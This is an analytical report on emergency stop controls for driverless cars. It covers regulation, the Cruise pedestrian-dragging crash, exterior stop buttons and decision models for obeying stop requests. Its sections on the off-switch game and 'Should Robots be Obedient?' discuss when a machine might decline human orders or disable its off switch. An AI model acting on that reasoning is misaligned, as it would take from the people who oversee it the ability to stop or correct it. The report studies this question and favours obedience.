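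But some requirements would be easy to test. An inspector can press the button and check whether the car begins to slow within one second. The inspector can also check whether the symbol is the same in every car, whether a seated wheelchair user can reach the control, and whether a press during hard braking leaves the deceleration unchanged. Companies could still try different ways of choosing a stopping place. If NHTSA relies on its defect powers alone, it usually learns of a poor design through complaints or injuries, after the cars are on the road.

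The table compares the three approaches that have a public text or a detailed public account.

| | 2019 industry procedure | EU regulation, 2022 text | US brake proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of asking | Emergency stop, always available | Means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre | Expected, in a form the manufacturer chooses |
| Stopping place | Immediately available place, otherwise in the lane | Safest possible place | No position |
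| Braking | Controlled, no figure | Aim of at most 4.0 m/s² | No position for stop requests |
| After the stop | Warning about passing vehicles | Doors unlock when safe; a way out at standstill | No position |
| Moving off again | After authorisation, for example by the fleet operator | After self-checks or an operator's confirmation | No position |

### A car already on the road without a pedal

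Tesla began commercial Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without waiting for the new brake rule. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and Tesla told the agency that the Cybercab complied with every applicable standard. NHTSA is investigating how far this claim depended on deciding that some standards did not apply.

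A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, according to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). It asked how a car without a pedal meets the rule that a foot control must activate the brakes. That rule remains in force until NHTSA changes it. The agency also asked whether Tesla had relied on temporary controls to certify the car and, if so, how it could remove them without violating the ban on disabling required safety equipment. The questions do not establish that Tesla used temporary controls in this way.

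Tesla answered NHTSA's questions about the Cybercab's safety by a 30 October deadline and asked the agency to keep the response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which relays a report by Electrek. The only substantial public document was a 30-page guide for emergency responders. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of the answers. NHTSA had not concluded that the car broke any standard.

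Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, saw no reasonable way to interpret the rules that would allow the Cybercab to comply, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Tesla could have applied for an exemption, but this would have limited it to 2,500 vehicles a year.

The questions that have become public are about the missing pedal and the certification, not how well the STOP button or the door lever works. Tesla could therefore win the argument about the pedal without showing how hard the car brakes after a passenger pulls the lever, or at what speed the lever's effect changes. It could also lose and fit a pedal that passengers couldn't use safely, because the car has no steering wheel.

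### The United Nations, Britain, Japan and China

Many countries base their vehicle rules on texts from the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations. The forum was due to vote in June 2026 on two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring of vehicles in service.

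Under this approach, a manufacturer should have to justify in the safety case how its vehicle responds to stop requests, as part of the system's interaction with its users. The manufacturer can then account for the road, the speed and standing passengers better than a single limit can. But two manufacturers can justify two different buttons, which doesn't help a rider who switches companies. An accompanying guide could narrow the differences. The draft described in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers interactions between the automated driving system (ADS) and its users, with refinements planned for a meeting in September 2026.

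The American delegation announced in January that the United States would publish the draft global regulation for public comment. That could give NHTSA another chance to take a position on passengers' requests to stop, and a more suitable one than a standard about brake hardware.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company with a permit to run an automated passenger service must publish reports on how it safeguards passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people. A good report would describe the stop controls and who can reach them, although the Act does not prescribe any controls. Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023 on condition that a designated supervisor is on board or monitors the vehicle remotely. A passenger's call can therefore reach a responsible person, but this condition alone does not determine what the vehicle should do in the meantime.

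To deal with slow operators, China's transport ministry asked in December 2023 guidelines for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Baidu had more than 500 cars in Wuhan when about 100 of them stopped in March 2026, so that ratio would have meant at least 167 officers, more than one for each stranded car. Passengers still could not get through. Their calls may have gone to a customer service desk instead of the safety officers, or the fault that stopped the cars may have also affected the connection. In either case, a rule on the number of staff needs to be paired with one on how quickly they answer.

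China is also preparing a national regulation on automated driving. According to UNECE, China's delegate told the UN working group in January that the regulation follows the draft global one but adds more detailed provisions. If these include a time limit for responding to a passenger's request, China will have settled a question that the European Commission left open in 2022 and NHTSA has so far declined to address.

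## Should people outside the vehicle be able to stop it?

People outside should probably be able to stop a driverless vehicle moving at about walking pace or slower, and to keep a stopped one from moving. The need is greatest when the vehicle is empty, because nobody on board can request a stop, or when someone is trapped underneath and the automated driving system (ADS) has not detected them. In faster traffic, a person on foot cannot reach the vehicle safely, and a stop triggered by a stranger could cause a secondary collision.

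### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco started crossing Fifth Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath.

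Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
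| −0.25 s | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | The car detects a wheel fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |
| About 2 min | A bystander's call reaches 911 |
| About 8 min | Emergency crews ask remote staff to keep the car where it is |

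The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Exponent found that the automated driving system had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error made it search for another place.

According to Koopman, the car might have continued dragging her for up to 100 feet (30 m). It stopped early only because her legs held back one wheel, and the car treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault.

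Cruise told NHTSA in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the same mistake could happen again after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. It recalled 950 driving systems and wrote a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary that night.

One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The ADS briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person. Somebody standing beside the car could have understood immediately what had happened, and this is the best argument for letting people outside stop the car.

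### Could a bystander have pressed a button in time?

No bystander could realistically have stopped the car from dragging the woman, because it stopped for only a twentieth of a second and set off again 1.83 s after hitting her. Exponent estimates that drivers take 2.0 to 3.0 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

A bystander might have shortened the dragging by pressing a stop button. If someone 5 m away had needed 2 s to react to the impact, 1.7 s to run to the car and 1 s to find and press the button, they would have pressed it 4.7 s after the impact. Braking at 3 m/s², the car would have stopped about a second later, roughly three seconds earlier than it did. But a bystander who saw the car stop would have had no reason to run for the button until the car moved again. On the same assumptions, that person would have pressed the button 6.5 s after the impact, when the car was already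 slowing down.

The button's position would also have mattered. The Nissan stood close to the car's left side, so a single button there would have been hard to reach. A cycle lane with flexible posts separated the car's right side from the pavement.

Remote staff were also too late. According to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024), the car had already begun to pull over when a three-second video of the crash appeared on their screens. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

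A better remedy is for the car to wait for remote assistance after a collision. Koopman argues that a brief wait is justified even though it keeps the lane blocked. His *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Waiting would also make an outside button far more useful, because a bystander who needs five seconds to act could press it during a 30-second wait but not during a pause of a twentieth of a second.

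The button must also hold the car where it is. A button that only requested a pull-over, as most robotaxi passenger controls do, would have triggered the same manoeuvre that dragged her.

A button could have made the rescue safer after the car's final stop. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel investigation, firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free the woman at 9:40 p.m., about 11 minutes after the crash. They had asked staff in Arizona to keep the car still, and had to trust that it would not move again. Cutting the power is a poor way to stop a moving car, but this one was already stationary, and a button that disconnected the drive motor and applied the parking brake would have made the firefighters more certain that it would stay still.

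### A proposal to make the button compulsory

In December 2025 Lauren Weinstein, who runs an internet mailing list about privacy, called for a law requiring an obvious emergency stop button on the outside of every self-driving vehicle that has no safety driver. The button proposed in Weinstein (2025), *By LAW, autonomous vehicles need an external EMERGENCY STOP button!*, would work only when the vehicle is stationary or moving slowly. Weinstein argues that opening an app or making a phone call takes too long in an emergency, whereas people can bang on a human driver's window and shout a warning.

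Pressing a stop button on the outside of a driverless vehicle is like shouting to a driver, except that a shout can also tell the driver what is wrong, so the driver can decide whether to stop, wait or reverse. The button should therefore also open a call to the remote operator, so that the person who pressed it can explain the problem.

Weinstein's post does not define "slowly". A limit of about 6 km/h would let people use the button while walking beside the car. At 12 km/h they would have to run, but a limit below that could have disabled the button when the Cruise car was dragging the woman fastest. A limit of 15 km/h would cover that case with a small margin. Braking in lane from that speed at 3 m/s² takes 1.4 s and about 3 m, which leaves little danger of a serious collision from behind.

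Letting the button work at higher speeds might encourage people to chase moving cars. The law could avoid this by allowing the button to work up to 15 km/h and requiring a label that tells people to use it only if they can reach it without stepping into the car's path.

### What Japan requires of delivery robots

Japan already requires an outside stop button on small delivery robots that use pavements under remote control. The rule took effect on 1 April 2023, according to *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, a summary of the law on the website of Japan's economy ministry. It sets these requirements:

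- The emergency stop must work by a push button.
- People must be able to operate the button easily from both the front and the rear of the robot.
- The button must differ strongly from its surroundings in the lightness, hue or saturation of its colour.

Anyone who wants to run such a robot must first notify the prefecture's public safety commission and state in the notification where the emergency stop is. The wording seems to allow either one button that people can reach from both ends or a separate button at each end.

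In a 2023 notice on the new system, the Kagoshima prefectural police explain that the robot's operator is not nearby, so police need to know in advance where the operator is and how to contact them. The Shimane prefectural police (2024) consider an operator "remote" if they are too far away to stop the robot at once, which generally means more than about 1 to 2 m. The button lets people on the pavement stop the robot immediately, which the remote operator is too far away to do.

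These delivery robots are much easier to stop safely than a car. *自動配送ロボット等の制度整備の検討状況について*, an earlier presentation on the plans, gives a maximum speed of 6 km/h and a maximum size of 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high. The robots must also give way to pedestrians. A robot at 6 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² stops within half a metre, and it usually has pedestrians behind it rather than a lorry. The Japanese rule is therefore a good model for a robotaxi at the kerb but not for one in moving traffic.

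Even at the kerb, a car needs its stop buttons in different places from a delivery robot's. Pressing a button on the front of a robot moving at walking pace is not very dangerous, but nobody should have to stand in front of a car to stop it. Buttons near the car's rear corners, one on each side, would keep people out of its path when it drives forwards.

### Stopping a self-parking car from outside

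A car with automated valet parking drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space and back. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for these systems to the European Commission's rules on automated vehicles in March 2026. In one test, called "Deactivation outside the vehicle", the tester performs an "override action" from outside while the car is driving itself. The car then leaves the minimal risk condition, so the override presumably stops it first. The car may leave that condition if somebody switches it to manual mode and drives it.

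The Commission does not require a button for this test or specify who may use the override. An owner's phone app or a switch in the car park's control room might be enough, but neither would help a stranger whose child is behind the car. The manufacturer selects the tests relevant to where the system will operate, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

Outside control matters more during automated parking because the car may be empty by design. If a manufacturer does not allow occupants, the system must work only when no person or animal is inside.

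The Commission limits these cars to 30 km/h, and manufacturers have to set the maximum speed to suit the car park, including how narrow it is. At 30 km/h, an in-lane stop takes only about 12 m. Other cars nearby are usually slow too, and an empty car has no passengers who could fall. An unneeded stop might block an aisle for a few minutes, but this is far less dangerous than stopping on a fast road. It is therefore reasonable to make stopping easier in a car park, where children and people with trolleys walk among the cars.

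However, a button on the bodywork would be useless on a car passing at 30 km/h. If a person standing still can reach a 1.5 m stretch of the car's path, the button is within reach for less than 0.2 s. In a car park, buttons on pillars would work better and could halt every self-parking car on that level. The car park's operator can install them, but installing them along every street in a city would be impractical. Such buttons would depend on a radio link, so the cars should also stop if they lose the connection. The Commission has a separate test to check that cars handle a lost connection safely.

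### Harassment, traffic cones and pranks

The people who most want to stop a robotaxi may have bad reasons. In September 2024 a man stepped in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco and asked the passenger, Amina, for her phone number, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. A second man joined him, and the car stood in the street for a few minutes. When Amina called support, the operator had already seen the men through the car's cameras.

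Waymo said passengers can use its usual pull-over and support controls, contact 911 or change their destination. None of these makes a blocked car drive away. The man had to stay in front of the car to keep it stopped, but with an outside button he could have stopped it and then walked round to the passenger's door.

Former employees told Mathews that people also put traffic cones on top of Cruise's cars to make them pull over, and that others threw rocks at the windscreens or slashed the tyres. One man repeatedly chased the cars with a hatchet, sometimes while passengers were inside. A button that worked at traffic lights would have let him keep a car there after the light turned green.

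Pranks are harder to deter outside the car than inside. The company knows who booked the ride, and a passenger who stops the car also delays their own trip. A passer-by can press a button and walk away unidentified. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each stop within reach of 2,000 people a day, and one person in a million presses the button for fun. That makes two pranks a day, or about 700 a year. If one person in 100,000 presses it, there are 20 a day.

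Real emergencies like the Cruise collision are much rarer. Cruise estimated in its recall report that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If those 1,000 cars drove a million miles a week in total, there would be one such collision every 10 to 100 weeks. People could also use the button for other reasons, such as stopping a car to free a strap caught in its door, but most presses might still be pranks.

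If a press holds the car for only 30 seconds, a harassed passenger can soon get away, but the car could also drive off with somebody underneath it. If only the remote operator can release the car, the trapped person is safer, but the harassed passenger has to wait for an answer. A possible compromise is to let passengers release the car unless it has recently detected a collision. The Cruise car misjudged the kind of collision but did detect one, so under this rule it would have stayed where it was until the operator had checked the cameras.

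### What a button adds to standing in the way

People can already stop most robotaxis by standing in front of them, as Amina's harassers did, so a public button would give troublemakers less new power, and bystanders less new protection, than it might seem. If someone beside a slow car is about to be hurt and the car's ADS is working, a bystander can usually stop it by stepping well ahead of it and waving.

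Stepping in front of a driverless car to stop it is dangerous if the car is close or has not detected the bystander. A car at 30 km/h whose automated driving system (ADS) reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 7.5 m to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps out much closer than that. If the ADS has failed to detect one person, it may also fail to detect a second person who steps out to stop the car.

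Running to the button is also risky, because the bystander has to approach a car that may turn, reverse or pull away, perhaps with other traffic passing. If the ADS detects somebody running towards the car, it will probably slow down anyway. The button is then useful mainly for keeping the car still afterwards, so that the bystander can leave to call an ambulance or help the injured person instead of having to stay in front of the car to block it.

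### A control for police and fire crews

Companies could instead reserve the outside control for emergency crews, for example by putting it behind a locked flap. This would prevent most pranks and make it harder for harassers to hold a car in place, but bystanders couldn't use the control before crews arrived. In the Cruise case, crews arrived between 9:33 and 9:38 p.m., according to Luu's notes, at least four minutes after the crash and long after the dragging had ended.

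| | Public button | Control for emergency crews |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest likely use in the Cruise case | About 5 s after the impact | 4 to 9 minutes after the impact |
| Most useful for | Keeping a car still when someone is trapped | Securing the car during a rescue, or clearing it out of the way |
| Main risk | Pranks and harassment | Copied keys, and crews who do not know how it works |
| Power it should give | Holding the car still | Holding the car still and moving it a short distance |

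Emergency crews often have to phone the company. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, wants all companies to use the same procedures for immobilising a car, opening its doors and contacting remote staff. He said in a Bloomberg article carried by the Los Angeles Times that a firefighter on a four-minute response has no time to research which company's vehicle is in the way. Waymo has a specialised team that coordinates with emergency services and a hotline for them, but calls to the hotline faced delays during San Francisco's power failure in December 2025.

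Nobody appears to have published typical waiting times for these hotlines. Even a two-minute call would take half as long as the response Dwiggins describes. The quality of help may also vary. In March, US Senator Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance after finding that companies' standards and qualifications for remote assistance staff differed widely. Training emergency workers helps, and Waymo told Jalopnik that it had trained more than 15,000 of them. But a crew trained on one company's cars may not know how to stop another's.

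On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about what it called a clear pattern of vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. NHTSA (2026) called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It planned to schedule meetings with the companies by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

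The letter calls for vehicles to support emergency crews and "get out of the way", but does not request an outside stop control. A stop button alone would not achieve this, because pressing it would keep a robotaxi that is blocking a fire engine in place. Japan's law is more practical here, because it allows police to move a delivery robot as well as stop it. Firefighters can push a small robot aside by hand, but for a car they would need a control that releases the parking brake or drives the car slowly to the kerb.

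Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how NHTSA would penalise a company whose cars get in the way, although human drivers who do so can face fines or even jail. The agency may have a better opportunity to standardise the controls. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced that the agency had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for these companies since 2017, as well as national performance standards for automated vehicles. Either could include a common position and symbol for the emergency control.

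New state rules in Texas will require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and will strengthen oversight of their fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The state introduced the rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. A response plan is most useful if it lets a firefighter secure or move the car without phoning anyone. If each company writes its own plan with its own controls, crews in Texas will still face the problem that Dwiggins describes.

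A driverless car can have both a public stop button and a separate control for emergency crews. Anyone could use the button to stop a very slow car or keep a stationary one from moving, but only trained crews could use the other control to move the car. The remote operator would have to check with the crew before releasing the car, since a firefighter may be lying beneath it.

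## How can one tell whether a stopping rule prevents more harm than it causes?

An evaluator has to weigh the dangers a rule reduces against the unneeded stops it produces. Both are hard to observe, because when a vehicle obeys a stop request, nobody knows for certain what would have happened if it had driven on. The evaluator can use a simple formula to identify which quantities matter, then estimate them from tests, simulation and fleet records.

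### How likely must a real danger be?

Let p be the chance that a request reflects a danger that stopping would reduce. B is the harm that the stop then avoids, less any harm it causes, and C is the harm of an unneeded stop. On average, obeying avoids pB of harm and causes (1 − p)C, so it is better than driving on when

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose, for illustration, that stopping for a real danger on a quiet street avoids 50 times as much harm as an unneeded stop causes on average. Stopping then prevents more harm than it causes if the probability that the danger is real is above 1/51, or about 2%. The vehicle should therefore obey stop requests even if 19 out of 20 are mistaken, since 5% are still real.

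A stationary car is much more dangerous on a motorway. With C = 20 and the same B, the break-even probability rises to 20/70, or about 29%, so a vehicle that stopped on request would do more harm than good if only one request in 20 were justified. But B can also be higher on a motorway. If the car is heading for a road crew at 110 km/h, B might be 200, which lowers the break-even probability to about 9%.

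These figures compare an in-lane stop with doing nothing, but the vehicle can usually pull over instead. The formula still works if B is the extra harm an in-lane stop avoids compared with a pull-over, and C is the extra harm it causes. Suppose a pull-over avoids only 30 units of harm because it comes too late for some dangers, but causes little harm when nobody needed it.

| | Quiet street | Motorway |
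|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided in a real danger, in-lane stop | 50 | 50 |
| Harm avoided in a real danger, pull-over | 30 | 30 |
| Harm of an unneeded in-lane stop | 1 | 20 |
| Harm of an unneeded pull-over | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pulling over is better than driving on if p exceeds | 1.6% | 6% |
| Stopping in the lane is better than pulling over if p exceeds | 2.4% | 47% |

On the street, almost any request that justifies stopping at all justifies stopping in the lane. On the motorway, the vehicle should pull over instead for a wide range of values of p. At p = 35%, for example, stopping in the lane on the motorway avoids 4.5 units of harm on average compared with driving on, but pulling over avoids 9.2.

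The 30 units are an average over many kinds of danger. If a passenger feels ill, pulling over avoids more harm than stopping in the lane and also causes less, so it is better for any value of p. If there is floodwater 40 m ahead, pulling over may avoid no harm.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A vehicle that does not obey every request can err by ignoring one when the danger is real or by stopping when there is none. Suppose the automated driving system (ADS) can sort 1,000 requests into 600 with a 1% chance of being justified, 300 with a 10% chance and 100 with a 50% chance. The expected number of real dangers is then 86. The table compares obeying with driving on, again using B = 50.

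| Requests the vehicle obeys | Real dangers ignored | Unneeded stops | Total harm if C = 1 | Total harm if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 914 | 914 | 18,280 |
| Those with a 10% or 50% chance | 6 | 320 | 620 | 6,700 |
| Only those with a 50% chance | 36 | 50 | 1,850 | 2,800 |
| None | 86 | 0 | 4,300 | 4,300 |

Raising the threshold always means fewer unneeded stops but more failures to stop for real dangers, and the best threshold depends on the road. Only better information reduces both errors. For example, a separate button for illness would help because the vehicle would no longer have to infer whether the passenger has seen something ahead.

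The ADS's failure to detect a danger is weaker evidence against a stop request than it seems, because passengers have most reason to press the switch when the ADS has missed something. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are justified, and the ADS detects nothing in 30 of those (60%) and in about 900 of the 950 unjustified ones (95%). About 3% of the requests made when the ADS detects nothing are then justified, compared with 5% of all requests. This difference is too small to change the decision on the quiet street, where the vehicle should still stop.

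### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) covers when a machine gains by letting a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being switched off has a value of 0.

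The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead and E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then never costs the robot anything, because it still gets to do everything that is good for the person. It gains whenever the robot's beliefs leave room for both a good and a bad result.

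Suppose a driverless car's driving on is worth 1 if the road is safe and −50 if there is a danger, stopping is worth 0, and the chance of danger is 1%. Always driving on is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 on average. A perfect passenger would stop the car only when there is a danger, which raises the average to 0.99. A more realistic passenger might stop the car in 10% of the safe cases and miss 20% of the dangers. The average is then 0.79, so letting this passenger stop the car is still better than always driving on, despite the many mistakes.

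On the motorway, where an unneeded stop counts as a loss of 20, driving on is worth 19.3 and deferring to the same passenger is worth 17.7. Ignoring this passenger is therefore better than stopping in the lane at every press. Deferring would be better only if the passenger stopped the car in fewer than about 2% of the safe cases.

For people who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the probability of allowing the action is

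π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the person is. At β = 0 the person is perfectly rational, and as β grows the choice becomes random. With β = 10, the person in the street example would wrongly stop the car in 48% of the safe cases but would overlook fewer than 1% of the dangers, because the mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

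Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P

Here π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and P is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from the information in the person's choice, and the second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. Deferring therefore helps when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on the action's actual value.

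Their example of the opposite case is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler would hardly understand a fault in its driving. They add that this argument does not apply to an adult with a physical disability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulated the model and described the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

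Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the system produced the most value when the machine's uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but making it as uncertain as possible would make it ineffective. For a robotaxi, the 1% chance of danger in the example should therefore be based on how often the fleet has actually overlooked dangers, not just on how confident the software is at that moment.

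### Where the game differs from a moving car

The robot in the game can wait for an answer, but a moving car has to treat silence as permission to continue, even if the passenger is asleep. The game's assumption about mistakes is also too optimistic, because a passenger looking at a phone will overlook a fatal danger as easily as a trivial one. The mistake depends on what the passenger can see, not on how much is at stake.

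In the game, setting the value of being off at 0 doesn't affect the result, because only the difference in value between going on and stopping matters. On a road, that difference depends partly on the traffic behind, so a passenger can be right about the danger ahead and still make the wrong choice. The game also includes only one person, whereas the driver behind and the child in the road have as much to lose as the passenger but have no switch to press.

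Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their game, which is that the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. If it had other sources, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, gathering information and then deciding. A car's cameras constantly supply new information, so the game gives no firm reason for the car to obey before checking them. The argument for obeying quickly has to be based on how far the car travels while it checks.

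The game mainly models uncertainty about what a person wants. But a passenger and a robotaxi company both want to avoid a collision, so they are more likely to disagree about the facts than about the goal. The researchers note in a footnote that a robot that knew the person's wishes exactly could still choose a disastrous action if it lacked a fact the person knew. A stop switch is most valuable in this situation.

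### When obedience is the safer mistake

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders and can decline any of them. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a car might include speed and distance from other vehicles. The person giving the orders knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders. It then picks the action with the highest estimated value.

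"Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that always obeying a person is the best policy only if that person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that correctly infers how much the person values each feature of an outcome can do better by sometimes declining orders. In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features, the robot's advantage over one that always obeyed grew as it learned and obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. The more irrational the person was, the larger the eventual advantage, but the longer the robot took to achieve it.

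However, a robot whose model leaves out features that matter to the person obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Including irrelevant features is much less harmful, because it makes the robot more obedient and the robot still learns to do better in the end. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

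The model used by an automated driving system (ADS) could realistically lack features that matter to a decision to stop. If the software treats smoke only as poor visibility, it cannot account for a passenger who wants to stop because there may be firefighters behind the smoke. The passenger's order then appears irrational because the model is incomplete.

The researchers also tested a way to detect this. The robot obeyed the first ten orders regardless of its own calculations, and checked whether its model could explain each order individually. If the model often could not, the robot kept obeying. A robotaxi company could run a similar check on its records. If passengers keep stopping cars where the software finds no reason to stop, the company should suspect a fault in the software before blaming the passengers.

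Other parts of the model suit taxis less well. It assumes that one situation does not affect the next, but a car that stops in a lane creates the next situation it has to handle. The robot in the model also learns from a long series of orders by one person, while a taxi passenger might make one emergency request in a lifetime. The company can pool requests from all its passengers, but it doesn't know how prone each one is to panic. One of the study's estimation methods is useful here because it leads to the same actions whatever error rate the designer assumes for the person. The study's advice on cars allows for mistakes by either the car or the person: a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

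### Rating the hazards before the car drives

Engineers have to design the switch before they can observe real stop requests, so they rate each hazardous failure in advance under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They rate its severity (S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure could cause harm (exposure, E0 to E4), and how hard it is for people to avoid that harm (controllability, C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest). The three ratings determine how rigorous the design must be, from level A up to level D. The ratings below are illustrative.

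| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty switch triggers full braking on a motorway | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The same fault, but the hardware limits braking to 3 m/s² | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| The vehicle ignores a press after the ADS has missed a danger | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |

Limiting how hard the vehicle brakes makes accidental braking much easier for drivers behind to cope with. The method also requires more protection against accidental braking than against an ignored request, because passengers seldom need the switch. This is a sensible guide to the quality of components, but it does not settle whether the vehicle should obey a request to stop, because engineers who assess each failure separately do not subtract the harm a rule causes from the harm it prevents.

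Passengers can press a working switch by mistake, so the analysis also has to cover more than component failures. The European Commission's definition of operational safety covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and errors by occupants. The Commission also suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an overall target that a manufacturer could use.

Suppose a company allots 1% of that target, or one death per billion hours, to unneeded stops. The earlier estimate for English motorways without a hard shoulder was one injury collision for every 900 to 1,600 detected stops. If one in 50 of those collisions killed somebody, there would be one death for roughly every 60,000 stops, and the fleet could make about one unneeded in-lane stop on such a road every 16,000 hours without exceeding its allotment. It might be able to stop more often than that, because a broken-down car probably stands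 there longer than a robotaxi that can drive away. Even so, unneeded stops on fast roads quickly use up a safety target.

### Model drivers and a car behind

Anyone comparing stopping rules has to make assumptions about how other drivers behave. When an automated vehicle joins or crosses traffic that has priority, the European Commission assumes that drivers in that traffic react in 1.5 s and should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². The rule was not written for stop requests, but the same values can be applied to them. If a driver is following 1.0 s behind at 50 km/h, the vehicle in front could then brake at no more than about 2.5 m/s², which is almost exactly Japan's limit for buses.

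The result depends on the driver model used. With the attentive driver in the earlier following-gap calculation, the limit was about 5.8 m/s². An evaluator should therefore publish the model with the result, because nobody can properly check a comparison like Waymo's in Santa Monica without it.

The evaluator also needs a model of how quickly passengers react. The Commission expects an ADS travelling at 40 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who steps into its path with 1.18 s to spare, provided that the pedestrian was visible for 0.72 s beforehand. The car would therefore reach the pedestrian 1.9 s after the pedestrian became visible, just before a passenger who needs 2 s could press the switch. The switch can make little difference in situations the ADS is supposed to handle. To measure its benefit, testers have to make the ADS miss the hazard deliberately, for example by deleting the pedestrian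 from its sensor data.

Researchers can replay a recorded crash many times in simulation and change one thing in each run. The driverless car might continue, stop in its lane or pull over, and the passenger might press the switch after one second, after three seconds or not at all. The simulated drivers behind must be able to react, because a following car that only repeats its recorded movement will hit the driverless car when it stops earlier, even if the real driver would have braked.

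A replay that leaves out the traffic behind will make the hardest stop look best. Suppose the driver behind is travelling at 50 km/h, follows 0.5 s back in 10% of replays, 1 s in 30% and 2 s in 60%, and is distracted in one replay in ten. With the reaction times and braking assumed earlier for a dry road, a stop at 7 m/s² leads to a rear-end collision in 46% of replays, while a stop at either 4 or 3 m/s² leads to one in 4%. The evaluator should also record impact speeds, because the remaining collisions are milder at 3 m/s² than at 4 m/s².

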